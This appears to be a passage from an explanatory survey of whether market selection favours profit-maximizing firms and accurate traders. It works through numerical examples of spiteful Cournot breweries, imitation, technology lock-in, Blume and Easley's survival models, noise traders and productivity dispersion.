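If the rival stays at 30 barrels, the aggressive brewery gives up £225 a week in profit but costs its rival £450. It now earns 50% more than the rival. If both grow by reinvesting their profits, the brewery that stopped maximizing profit will grow faster.

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used this kind of behavior to show that, contrary to Friedman's claim, profit maximization does not always summarize the conditions for survival. The claim can fail when firms have market power, meaning that their own output affects the price. Schaffer pointed out that a "spiteful" firm lowers its own chances of survival but lowers its competitors' chances more, so it is more likely to survive than they are.

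Suppose each brewery also pays £600 a week in rent. Both can afford it while they brew 30 barrels each. If one raises its output to 45, it still makes £75 a week, while its rival loses £150. Even if the rival cuts its output to 22.5 barrels, which is its best reply, it loses £93.75 a week and eventually closes.

The choice of 45 barrels is not arbitrary. If the breweries make x and y barrels, each earns 90 − x − y on every barrel, so the first brewery's lead over the second is

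(x − y)(90 − x − y) = (90x − x²) − (90y − y²)

The part that depends on x is largest when x is 45, so a brewery gets its biggest lead by making 45 barrels, whatever its rival does. If both make 45, the price falls to £30, the cost of making a barrel, which is the textbook price for a market with a great many sellers.

*The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small* (Alós-Ferrer and Ania, 2002) describes the result in terms of evolutionary stability. An output is evolutionarily stable if, once every firm has adopted it, a single firm that tries something else earns no more than the others. Biologists usually apply this test to an infinite population. Schaffer's *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* had adapted it to small populations, where one member's behavior changes everyone else's results. Thirty barrels each fails the test, because a brewery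 that switches to 45 earns more than its rival. Forty-five each passes, because a brewery that cuts its output to 30 raises its own profit from nothing to £450 but its rival's to £675.

So the claim about survivors is false in this market. Whether the claim about market outcomes is true depends on which kind of maximizer the economist means. Maximizers who take the price as given would produce until it fell to £30, as the spiteful breweries do. Two maximizers who knew that their output affected the price would charge £60.

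Friedman could answer that the aggressive owner is maximizing profit over a longer period. If the rival closes, the remaining brewery can sell its 45 barrels at £75 each and earn £2,025 a week before rent. With two sellers and a straight demand line, 45 barrels is also a monopolist's best output. The answer is fair if the owner planned this, but Schaffer's argument doesn't require a plan. If rent is low enough for both breweries to survive, the aggressive one may earn less than £900 for as long as its rival stays at 30 barrels.

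The aggressive brewery can also gain without driving its rival out of business. It earns more than £900 if the rival cuts output to 22.5 barrels. An owner who cares only about profit may therefore earn more by hiring a manager who cares about sales. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, discusses a 1984 model by John Vickers in which every owner reasons this way. For the two breweries, the model implies that each manager makes 36 barrels and each owner earns £648, which is less than they would earn if neither had hired such a manager.

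### Copying the most profitable firm

Firms can arrive at the same output without wanting to beat each other. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo 1996, published in *Econometrica* in 1997) considers firms that copy successful ones. A "Walrasian" outcome, named after the economist Léon Walras, is one in which price equals marginal cost.

The proof assumes that a fixed number of firms with the same costs sell the same good, and that each can see what all the others produced and earned. From time to time a firm reconsiders its output and copies the output of whichever firm earned the most in the last period. Occasionally a firm picks an output at random instead. Vega Redondo proved that as these random choices become rarer, the share of the time in which every firm produces the competitive output approaches 100 percent.

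Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, explain why. While the price is above the cost of a barrel, the firm that sells the most earns the most, so the others copy it and total output rises. If the price falls below cost, the firm that sells the least loses the least, so the others copy that firm and output falls.

The competitive output is also hard to leave. Schipper (2001) shows this in a short version of the proof in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*. If all firms share some other output, one suitable experiment is enough to take the market to the competitive output. But if a single firm experiments when all firms are at the competitive output, it does worse than the rest and goes back to copying them. Suppose each of the two breweries experiments in one month out of 100. At least one of them will experiment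 about every four years, but both will do so in the same month only about once in 800 years.

Schipper extended the result to other situations in which each person's gain depends on a total, such as a shared fishery. If people there copy whoever earns the most, they end up fishing until their time would be worth just as much elsewhere, so the fishery no longer benefits anyone. In the beer market, the breweries also lose, but drinkers gain from the lower price.

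Vega Redondo's result depends on the firms having identical costs. Suppose one brewery pays £100 a week less in rent and both make 45 barrels. If that brewery happens to try 40, it earns £200 before rent and its rival earns £225, but its lower rent leaves it £75 ahead. The rival then copies the 40 barrels, wrongly attributing the higher profit to the lower output. Through more small steps like this, the breweries can drift to any shared output. Apesteguia and colleagues proved that even a tiny difference in fixed costs has this effect, provided firms can adjust their output finely enough.

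They then tested the theory on 45 students at University College London, who played 60 rounds in groups of three. The price was again 120 − Q, but production cost nothing, so each student's Cournot output was 30 and competitive output was 40. Students could choose outputs from 20 to 40. Nobody told them how their choices determined their earnings, and after each round they saw only what each member of the group had chosen and earned. In eight of the 15 groups, one member received a bonus of 50 points a round, which works like a lower fixed cost.

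Simulations of imitating firms had predicted that profits, excluding the bonus, would be over a third higher in the groups with the bonus. But the students' profits were about 40 percent below the Cournot level both with and without it. The students produced 34.1 units on average without the bonus and 34.7 with it, and their most common choice was 40 units.

These averages are still closer to the Cournot output than to the competitive one, and students who knew so little about the game could do little except imitate and experiment. Apesteguia and colleagues partly address this second concern by citing two earlier experiments in which people competed harder when they could see their rivals' results, even if they already had all the information they needed to find the Cournot output. However, no student in Apesteguia and colleagues' own experiment could go bankrupt, so it tests imitation but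 not whether profit-maximizing firms go out of business.

### Rivals next door and firms elsewhere

Spite pays for a brewery whose only competitor is across the street. But if several towns have two breweries each, a spiteful brewery gains on its neighbor while falling behind the breweries in other towns, whose profits it can't affect. Ireland worked out how much this matters, assuming that a new strategy spreads only if it earns more than the average of all other firms everywhere. If N is the total number of firms, n the number in each market, p the price, c the cost of a unit and ε the elasticity of demand, the stable markup is

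(p − c)/p = (N − n)/(nε(N − 1))

With only one market, N equals n and the markup is zero. As the number of markets grows, the markup approaches 1/(nε), the markup profit-maximizing Cournot sellers would charge. The results below are for towns with two breweries each, before rent.

| Number of towns | Barrels per brewery | Price | Profit per brewery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | £30 | £0 |
| 2 | 33.8 | £52.50 | £759 |
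| 5 | 31.2 | £57.69 | £863 |
| 50 | 30.1 | £59.80 | £897 |

Adding a second town is enough to remove most of the effect, and outside investment might do the same. If the only lender in town backs whichever of the two breweries earns more, a brewery can win funding by overproducing, as long as this reduces its rival's profit more than its own. But investors who can choose among breweries all over the country will prefer towns where nobody overproduces.

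The question matters less when the town has more breweries. With n maximizing breweries, the Cournot price is £30 + £90/(n + 1), which is £60 with two, £38.18 with ten and £30.89 with 100. With that many sellers, maximizers already charge almost the competitive price, so replacing them with spiteful firms would hardly change what customers pay.

Ireland also considered fixed costs, arguing that other firms are unlikely to copy a strategy that bankrupts the firm that tried it. At a rent of £600, spite therefore raises output only until both breweries just break even, at about 36.9 barrels each and a price of £46.28. Profits are zero, as in a market where new competitors threaten to enter, although the model has no such competitors.

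Real newcomers may not restore profit maximization. If a spiteful brewery has driven out its rival and keeps making 45 barrels, a newcomer can earn at most £506.25 before rent. It could just survive at a rent of £500, but nobody would enter at £600. Foresight could help the existing owners more. Two brewers who expect to compete for many years may see where matching each other's increases will lead, and keep output down. They could even agree to make 22.5 barrels each and earn £1,012.50 each, which would leave drinkers even worse off than the Cournot equilibrium.

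### How a worse technology can win

In the brewery example, each firm's output makes its rival's output less valuable. Some technologies, by contrast, become more valuable as more people use them. The encyclopedia entry *path dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is more useful to a railway when more of the lines it connects with use it too. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people choosing one after another between two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them.

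Suppose there are two technologies, A and B, and that a people have already adopted A and b people have adopted B. R-types naturally prefer A, and S-types naturally prefer B. Each newcomer chooses whichever technology has the higher payoff for them when they arrive.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + a | 8 + 2b |
| S-type | 8 + a | 10 + 2b |

If the first three people to arrive are R-types, they all choose A. An S-type who comes next would get 11 from A and only 10 from B, so she chooses A too, despite her preference. Her choice increases A's lead, and everyone after her also chooses A. Yet B is better for both types once many people use it. After 100 people have adopted A, the next R-type gets 110 and the next S-type gets 108. If those 100 people had adopted B, the next R-type would get 208 and the next S-type 210.

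The same people can end up with either technology. If three R-types arrive before three S-types, all six choose A and their payoffs add up to 69. If the S-types arrive first, all six choose B and the total is 84. This is path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of early events and not only on which option is best.

The market locks in to the worse technology, A, a quarter of the time if the next person is equally likely to be either type and people toss a coin when the payoffs are equal. This can be worked out by tracking x = a − 2b, which rises by one with each new user of A and falls by two with each new user of B. Everyone chooses A once x reaches 3, and everyone chooses B once x falls to −3 or lower.

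In Arthur's own version, set out in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, A and B improve at the same rate. The market is certain to lock in eventually, and does so as soon as one technology's lead in users is large enough to win over the users who prefer the other. If the technologies do not improve with use, the market tends toward an even split.

Economists already knew that increasing returns could lead to several outcomes. Arthur recalled in *IR Book Preface* that they disliked this conclusion because nothing explained how a market came to "select" one of them. Small random events explain how the market ends up with one outcome.

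Every adopter in this example chooses the best option on arrival, so their choices are not evidence against maximization. But a firm selling B could run its business perfectly and still lose all its customers to a firm with an inferior product. And if A and B are production methods, the surviving firms will be using the one that earns everybody less.

Arthur found that rational expectations about later adopters can strengthen the tendency to lock in. If people also benefit from those who adopt the same technology after them, anyone who expects A to win has a reason to choose it at once, even if nobody else has yet, and the expectation is self-fulfilling. Arthur also concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily reverse lock-in.

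However, a company that owns the better technology has a reason to act early. Suppose the payoffs are in pounds, all newcomers are R-types, and the owner of B pays each one just enough, in whole pounds, to choose it. At the start, the owner needs to pay only £4 in total before newcomers choose B without being paid. The total rises to £12 if three people have already adopted A, and to £2,704 if 100 have. Even £2,704 could be a good investment if the owner expects thousands of customers and can charge them for using B. If nobody owns B, there may be nobody willing to make these payments.

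### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that it had won through this kind of feedback. Typists learned the layout that offices used, and offices bought machines that trained typists could operate. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments in which its greater speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of their return to full-time work.

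Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy's comparison was unfair and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in it. They put more trust in a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, in which typists took weeks to regain their old speed after switching to Dvorak's layout. With further practice, they improved less than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that QWERTY had faced real competition, because early typewriter makers had sold many different layouts and tested them against each other in public typing contests.

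Both keyboard studies used small groups of typists, and neither is a good basis for a claim about the whole economy. But David needed to show that Dvorak's layout was clearly better, and the evidence he cited doesn't show that. This weakens the QWERTY example more than it weakens Arthur's model, which shows only that a market can settle on a worse technology. The research institute IIASA, which issued an early version of Arthur's paper in 1983, nevertheless presents the QWERTY story as fact and describes Betamax as a better videotape format that lost to VHS.

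The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a market failure. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that lock-in is a serious failure only if people could have known about the better option and would have gained overall from switching to it. Suppose a new layout would save an office £500 over the years but retraining its typists would cost £800. The office is right to keep QWERTY, even if it was a poor choice in the 1870s. David held that path dependence and inefficiency are separate matters, and that history can determine which technology wins even when the winner is as good as any other.

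### Firms that climb different hills

A firm can also get stuck with a poor combination of practices for reasons unrelated to its rivals or to how many people use a technology. Daniel Levinthal studied this in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997), using a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Each firm makes N yes-or-no choices, such as whether to own its shops or pay its staff by results. The value of each choice depends on K of the others. Every combination of choices is a point on a landscape, with better combinations higher up. Like Alchian's grasshopper, a firm usually climbs by small steps, changing one choice at a time.

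If K is zero, the best option for each choice doesn't depend on the other choices. The landscape then has one peak, and every firm that keeps improving will reach it. Connections between choices create more peaks. With ten choices there are 1,024 combinations, each with ten neighbors that differ from it by one choice. If every choice affects the value of every other, a combination's value is independent of its neighbors' values, so it has a one in 11 chance of being better than all ten. The landscape therefore has about 93 peaks on average, only one of which is the highest.

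Levinthal found that on such landscapes a firm's starting point has a lasting effect, because it influences which peak the firm climbs. Firms that began with different practices can remain different even after each has improved as far as single steps allow. Selection can then remove the firms on lower peaks, but it can't move the survivors to a peak that no firm has found.

Newcomers help if their founders try combinations that no existing firm uses. Newcomers that copy the industry leader start on its peak and stay there. Planning also helps, because a firm that can judge two or three changes together may see a way off its current peak. With ten choices, though, it would have to consider ten single changes, 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which together cover only about a sixth of the alternatives.

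Levinthal also let conditions change, which moved the peaks. Firms with loosely connected choices could usually adapt step by step. Firms with tightly connected choices found it hard to adapt and failed more often. Their survival depended much more on whether they changed many practices at once.

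## If maximizers do win, does the market as a whole behave as theory says?

Levinthal's firms get stuck because they can't find the best combination of practices. But even if market selection has left only firms that make the most profitable use of their resources, prices and quantities may not match the textbook. Blume and Easley built their 2002 model to examine this case. They found that even when every firm maximizes profit, output and prices can swing back and forth forever, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

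### Profit and patience

In the model, a firm buys inputs in one period and sells its output in the next. Its owner can't borrow, lend or invest in other firms, so the firm can grow only out of its own earnings. Owners know future prices, and each decides how much of the firm's revenue to spend and how much to reinvest.

The owner's patience therefore matters as well as the firm's profit. Let R be the revenue that the last pound put into a firm brings in next period. Let β, the owner's discount factor, be the weight the owner gives to enjoyment next period compared with enjoyment now. Blume and Easley proved that firm k's share of all capital shrinks to zero if, for some other firm h, the ratio βₖRₖ/βₕRₕ, multiplied together over all periods, goes to zero:

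∏ₜ (βₖRₖₜ)/(βₕRₕₜ) → 0

In the simplest case, each owner reinvests a fraction β of revenue, so capital is multiplied by βR every period, where R is revenue per unit of capital. Suppose one firm earns 10 percent a period and its owner reinvests 90 percent of revenue, while another earns 6 percent and its owner reinvests 95 percent. Each period, the first firm's capital is multiplied by 0.99 and the second's by 1.007. If they start with equal capital and their returns stay the same, the more profitable firm has only 15 percent of their combined capital after 100 periods. Its owner reinvests less because of a preference for spending sooner, which isn't a mistake.

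If owners are equally patient, a firm that keeps earning at least some fixed proportion less than a maximizer with the same technology eventually disappears. This result doesn't cover a firm that is the only producer of something people need. Such a firm can't be driven out, however badly its owner runs it, because the price of its product would rise without limit as its output fell.

This model has no randomness. Blume and Easley report that Dutta and Radner (1999) reached a very different conclusion for firms with random profits. Owners who maximize the expected value of dividends take out any money above a certain reserve, and a long enough run of losses will eventually use up any fixed reserve.

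Suppose a firm gains £100 a month with probability three-quarters and otherwise loses £100. If its owners never keep more than £500 in it, it will go broke after about 60 years on average. If it starts with £500 and they take nothing out, the chance that it ever goes broke is 1 in 243. Dutta and Radner concluded that after a long time practically all surviving firms will be ones that did not maximize profit. But this can take a very long time. With a maximum reserve of £1,000, the same firm would last nearly 15,000 years on average.

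### Two potteries that never settle down

Blume and Easley also proved that if the firms' shares of capital stop changing while every technology is still in use, the market has reached a competitive equilibrium. Such an equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. This result leaves open whether the shares ever stop changing.

Their first example has two firms and two goods that people use together. Call the goods cups and saucers, both made from clay. From each unit of clay, one pottery makes 1 cup and 0.1 saucers, and the other makes 0.001 cups and 1 saucer. Both potteries maximize profit, and each can stand for many small identical ones with no influence over prices. If the cup pottery has a share a of the capital, it buys a share a of the clay, and total output is

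cups: x = a + 0.001(1 − a)

saucers: y = 0.1a + (1 − a)

The price of a cup divided by the price of a saucer is (x/y)ʳ⁻¹. The number r describes how strongly people want the two goods together. With r at −1, making 10 percent more cups per saucer lowers the relative price of a cup by 17 percent. With r at −3, it lowers it by 32 percent. The cup pottery's share of capital in the next period is

a × (xʳ⁻¹ + 0.1yʳ⁻¹)/(xʳ + yʳ)

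Suppose r is −3 and each pottery starts with half the capital. The potteries make about 0.50 cups and 0.55 saucers. Cups are scarcer, so a cup costs 1.46 times as much as a saucer, and the cup pottery's share of capital rises to 60.9 percent. In the next period the potteries make 0.61 cups and 0.45 saucers. A cup now costs 30 percent as much as a saucer, and the cup pottery's share falls to 38.6 percent. The table gives the cup pottery's share for three values of r.

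| Period | r = −1 | r = −2 | r = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| 3 | 52.5% | 46.7% | 38.6% |
| 4 | 55.0% | 63.8% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 53.5% | 41.2% | 35.6% |
| 6 | 54.4% | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Later | Settles at 54.1% | Alternates between about 36% and 79% | Keeps swinging |

The efficient steady state still exists when r is −2 or −3, but any small departure from it grows. Blume and Easley found that the shares settle down only if r is above about −1.49. Below that, the shares alternate between two values. Below −2.22 they cycle through four values, and the cycles get longer as r falls further. If r is negative enough, the path becomes chaotic. It never settles into a repeating cycle, and a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different path.

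These swings make consumers worse off. In the fourth period with r at −3, the potteries make 0.84 cups and 0.25 saucers. This leaves consumers only as well off as they would be with 58 percent of what the same clay yields in the efficient steady state.

The owners see each glut coming, but they can save only by investing in their own pottery, and in this example they reinvest the same fraction of revenue whatever return they expect. The example shows that the claim about market outcomes can be false even when every firm maximizes profit, which is why Blume and Easley concluded that Koopmans's criticism of Friedman was correct. It doesn't show that such cycles are common, because real potters could store unsold cups or put their money in a bank, which would dampen the swings.

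### Wasteful firms that drive out efficient ones

Both potteries use their clay efficiently, even though they make cups and saucers in the wrong proportions. But in Blume and Easley's second example, two of the four potteries waste clay. The mixed pottery makes 0.3 cups and 0.7 saucers from a unit of clay, while the two specialists could divide the same clay between them and make 0.3 cups and 0.76 saucers. The wasteful cup maker makes 0.9 cups and 0.15 saucers from a unit, while the specialists could make 0.9 cups and 0.19 saucers.

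Suppose r is −2 and the two specialists have nearly all the capital, which swings between them in a two-period cycle. The table shows how each pottery's share of capital would change over one cycle if the wasteful potteries start out too small to affect prices.

| Pottery | Cups per unit of clay | Saucers per unit of clay | Share multiplied by, when cups are scarce | Share multiplied by, when saucers are scarce | Over both periods |
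|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup specialist | 1 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Saucer specialist | 0.05 | 1 | 0.45 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| Wasteful cup maker | 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.82 | 0.58 | 1.06 |
| Mixed pottery | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.62 | 1.35 |

The cup specialist doubles its share and then loses half of it, so it ends where it started, even though its average gain is 25 percent a period. The mixed pottery's average gain is slightly lower, at 23 percent, but its share is 35 percent larger after the two periods because it never loses much. As with the bakery with a moderate number of workers and ovens, a firm can win without ever growing the fastest.

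In Blume and Easley's simulations, the more strongly people want cups and saucers together, the worse the specialists do.

| Value of r | Potteries that last |
|---|---|
| Above −1.71 | Both specialists, at the efficient steady state |
| −1.71 to −1.78 | Both specialists, in a cycle |
| −1.78 to −5.24 | Both specialists and the mixed pottery |
| −5.24 to −6.28 | The cup specialist and the mixed pottery |
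| −6.28 to −7.64 | The cup specialist and both wasteful potteries |
| Below −7.64 | Only the two wasteful potteries |

An efficient newcomer may also fail. Blume and Easley considered a market with only the two wasteful potteries and a very negative r, in which someone discovers the cup specialist's method, which any efficient market would use. A newcomer who starts with little capital loses it, and in the simulations even one who starts with a third of all the capital is driven out.

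Merging the two specialists would reverse the result. A single owner could move clay between cups and saucers each period, and at any prices would earn more than either wasteful pottery. By the theorem on survival, both wasteful potteries would then disappear. The merger lets one owner allocate capital between the specialists without giving them any new skill. The market had failed to do this because each specialist grew out of its own past profits.

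This is a more serious problem for Friedman than Nelson and Winter's warning that the most profitable rule can change with market conditions. All four potteries could be maximizing profit with the technology they have, so better management of any one of them would not help. Blume and Easley doubted that imitation and learning would make the selection argument work, because even if every firm became a maximizer, capital could still go to the wrong firms.

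### From selecting firms to selecting investors

Outside investors could stop the swings, because someone who foresaw a glut of cups would not put money into the cup pottery that period. Blume and Easley proved that if everyone has correct expectations and can lend and invest freely, the market is in a competitive equilibrium from the start, so selection isn't needed to bring it there.

If investors disagree, selection acts on them instead of on the firms, and investors who mistakenly keep a wasteful firm open may never run out of money. In one example with r at −3, the first investor always forecasts the prices that would hold if everyone were right. The second always puts 87.5 percent of his savings into the cup specialist and the rest into a wasteful pottery, which makes only 80 percent as much as the saucer specialist from the same clay.

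The first investor ends up with all the wealth only if she starts with more than 99.94 percent of it. Otherwise the second investor's money moves prices away from the ones she expects, and her share of the wealth can keep fluctuating between roughly 38 and 71 percent while the wasteful pottery stays open. This result depends partly on the rule Blume and Easley chose for how she divides her money between the two specialists. At the prices she expects, the specialists are equally good investments, so her beliefs don't determine the split. With other rules, she could end up with all the wealth from any starting point.

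The investor would also do better if her forecasts stayed correct whatever other investors did. In some of Blume and Easley's examples, an investor with such forecasts drives out a mistaken one. But if the mistaken investor moved all his money to a different firm every thirteenth period, she would have to know this in advance and move hers to compensate. Blume and Easley thought it unreasonable to assume such knowledge without explaining where it comes from.

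### Do traders with accurate beliefs win?

Economists had made a similar argument about financial markets. In 1964 Cootner wrote that people who forecast share prices better than others would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would carry more weight and bring prices closer to true values. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley use a simple betting market to explain when this argument holds.

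Suppose it rains on 60 percent of days, at random. Two people trade two claims, one that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. One correctly believes the chance of rain is 60 percent, and the other believes it is 50 percent. They save the same fraction of their wealth, and each divides those savings between the claims in proportion to their own beliefs. The price of the rain claim is then the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If they are equally rich, it is 55p.

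The accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, on each rainy day and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, on each dry day. The logarithm of this ratio rises by an average of 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.020 a day. At that rate, the accurate trader takes about 228 days to go from half the total wealth to 99 percent of it, and the price of the rain claim approaches 60p.

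In general, if the true chance is p and a trader believes it is q, the trader's inaccuracy is

I = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and the trader's survival index is ln β − I, where β again measures patience. Anyone with a lower index than somebody else in the market ends up with nothing. Three conclusions follow.

- If nobody is right, the least inaccurate trader wins. With beliefs of 50 and 65 percent, the price goes to 65p, not 60p.
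- Patience can make up for error. A trader who believes 50 percent and has a β of 0.98 drives out an accurate one whose β is 0.95, and the price goes to 50p.
- If two traders tie, the price may never settle. Beliefs of 50 and 69.5 percent are equally inaccurate, so with these two traders the price wanders between 50p and 69.5p forever.

Norman shows that traders' shares of consumption in this kind of market follow the replicator equation exactly under certain conditions, including logarithmic utility (the assumption that every doubling of consumption is worth the same).

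In 1992 Blume and Easley studied selection among rules for saving and betting, regardless of why traders used them. The rule with the highest expected growth rate of wealth won. Among traders who save the same share of their wealth, that rule is to divide bets in proportion to the true probabilities, which gamblers call the Kelly rule. Some rational people would choose a different rule because of their attitude to risk, and they could lose to traders whose rules no rational person would choose.

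That result changes if traders also decide how much to save. Sandroni showed in 2000 that equally patient traders survive only if their beliefs are correct. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley extended this to every Pareto optimal allocation in a broad class of economies, where attitudes to risk have no effect on who survives. Beliefs matter because people give up money in situations they think will not happen. Someone who is sure that it rains on half of all days thinks a decade with rain on 60 percent of days is practically impossible, and cheaply sells claims that pay out in such a decade to people who expect it.

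### The argument for noise traders

In two papers published in 1990 and 1991, De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued that noise traders, who mistakenly act on information unrelated to an asset's value, might still do well. Overconfident noise traders take more risk, so they can earn higher average returns than better-informed traders. De Long and his coauthors conceded that most individual noise traders would fall behind, but argued that a lucky few would become so rich that the group's share of wealth would grow.

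Blume and Easley replied with an example in which each trader bets on their own coin and doubles whatever they stake on the correct side. Each coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Informed traders stake 60 percent of their wealth on heads and 40 percent on tails, while noise traders, who think heads is 90 percent likely, stake 90 and 10. Heads multiplies an informed trader's wealth by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. For a noise trader, the figures are 1.8 and 0.2. The noise trader's average gain is 16 percent a toss, against 4 percent for the informed trader. But in a typical long run of tosses, a noise trader's wealth shrinks by about 25 percent a toss. After 100 tosses, a noise trader has about a 1 in 9,300 chance of being ahead of an informed trader whose coin matched the noise trader's on every toss.

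Blume and Easley showed that with any fixed number of traders, the noise traders' combined share of wealth eventually goes to zero. De Long and his coauthors had in effect made the number of traders infinite before letting time run, so some noise traders were always lucky enough to keep the group's share above zero.

That result holds in the very long run, but a few lucky noise traders can matter for some time before then. With a million traders of each type, all starting with the same wealth, the noise traders as a group would very probably be richer than the other group after 100 tosses, because a handful of them would have multiplied their money millions of times. After 1,000 tosses, the noise traders would have almost nothing.

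Blume and Easley also objected that the 1990 paper fixed the number of noise traders in advance, so it could not show whether those traders would survive. Their objection to the 1991 paper was that the traders' buying and selling did not affect prices. But if mistaken traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and better-informed traders might profit by betting against them.

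### When accurate traders lose

Accurate traders can profit from other people's mistakes only if they can bet against those mistakes. Economists call a market complete if people can trade claims on every possible event. Blume and Easley gave an example of an incomplete market in which two traders can save only by buying a single asset. The asset doubles their money, but one of them always expects it to triple. Given their preferences, the optimist saves more because he expects a higher return. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from 50 percent to 16.5 percent after four periods and 1.7 percent after ten.

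Blume and Easley admit that this example is contrived, since they chose its details to produce the result. Coury and Sciubba (2012) reached a more general conclusion in *Belief heterogeneity and survival in incomplete markets*. In their incomplete markets, a range of beliefs survives selection, and at least some of these beliefs never come to match the truth, however patient the traders are.

Economic growth can also weaken selection. Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that accurate traders win if there is a limit to the economy's total resources or to how averse people are to proportional risks, but not much more generally. Selection can also fail when traders' tastes differ. Suppose that in the rain market, the accurate trader has logarithmic utility and the trader who puts the chance of rain at 50 percent is half as averse to risk. A formula in Blume and Easley's survey implies that if the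 economy grows by more than about 4.1 percent a period, the mistaken trader ends up with everything. As people get richer, extra consumption loses its value more slowly for the less risk-averse trader, who therefore has more reason to keep saving.

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, gives a less convincing explanation of why mistaken traders survive. The paper uses the replicator equation with two types of trader, one more rational than the other. Rational traders earn more when there are many mistaken ones to exploit, and mistaken traders do better when rational ones keep prices accurate. In one numerical example, the market settles with 37.5 percent rational traders. But Zhang assumes these effects rather than deriving them from a model of trading. The same equations would eliminate mistaken traders if they gained nothing from the rational ones and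 careful trading cost nothing extra. Blume and Easley (2008) complained that economists often used replicator equations this way without good reason.

### Traders who learn

Real traders change their beliefs as evidence comes in. A Bayesian trader starts with a list of possible theories and gives more weight to those that have predicted better. Blume and Easley found that, other things being equal, selection favors Bayesians whose theories include the truth. They also found that, among these, selection favors the ones with the smallest range of theories, because traders with more to learn make more losing bets along the way.

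*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesians with no-regret learners, which use methods that computer scientists designed to work without a theory of how the market behaves. A trader's regret is the logarithm of the wealth that the best fixed division of bets, chosen with hindsight, would have produced, minus the logarithm of the trader's actual wealth. A no-regret learner's average regret per period falls toward zero.

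Easley and colleagues proved that this is not enough, because a trader survives only if their total regret stays within a fixed amount of every competitor's. A trader in the rain market who starts out considering every chance of rain from 0 to 100 percent has a regret of roughly ½ ln T after T days. By the usual standards of computer science, this trader has learned very well. But their wealth, relative to that of someone who knew the chance of rain from the start, shrinks like 1/√T. It falls to around a hundredth after 10,000 days and continues toward zero.

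But a Bayesian whose list leaves out the truth eventually loses to any no-regret learner, however small the error. A Bayesian who makes tiny random mistakes when updating also eventually loses to such a learner. Suppose the chance of rain is 60 percent and a trader is certain it is 61 percent. This trader loses only about 0.0002 a day in the logarithm of wealth, so the learner who started knowing nothing would need about 24,000 days to catch up.

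Easley and colleagues suggest two ways to combine the methods. A Bayesian can keep a little weight on every theory, in case conditions change and a discarded one becomes true. Or a trader can follow Bayes's rule while running a no-regret method alongside, and switch to that method if the Bayesian bets fall too far behind.

### Survivors and prices

As with firms, knowing which traders survive doesn't always tell us what prices will be. In the rain market, selection can at best make the price as accurate as the best trader's beliefs. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* (2019) shows that prices can become more accurate than any single trader's beliefs if all traders also learn from prices by naively adjusting their beliefs toward them.

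Prices can also reflect the beliefs of someone who has almost disappeared from the market. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026) considers an investor who is sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. She loses money from both errors, so her share of consumption can fall to zero. But the two errors can cancel out when valuing bonds that pay out in the distant future, and her beliefs can keep affecting the prices of those bonds.

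## How strongly do real markets select?

Theory doesn't settle how well selection works, because that depends on how much firms differ, how long the differences last, and whether the more profitable firms grow faster. Since the 1990s, economists have been able to study all three using records of individual plants and firms, and a few have tested directly whether firms pass up profit.

### Twice the output from the same inputs

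Output per hour of work, or labor productivity, is a poor guide to how well a plant is run, because it also depends on how many machines the workers have. Economists therefore often use total factor productivity (TFP), which compares output with all the measured inputs together:

TFP = Y / (KᵃLᵇMᶜ)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and M is materials. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, and economists often estimate them from each input's share of a firm's costs. This method is correct only if firms minimize costs, so using it to measure how far firms fall short already assumes some of the behavior in dispute.

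Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2010) reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity (TFP) makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th. The industries are narrowly defined, and in some the ratio is well above two. Syverson also cites estimates by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow that the ratio exceeds five to one in China and India. In the United States, gaps in labor productivity are wider than gaps in TFP. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Product Helps Us Understand Economic Performance By Industry* (2019) reports that in 2015 the plant at the 75th percentile took in about 150 percent more revenue per hour of work than the plant at the 25th.

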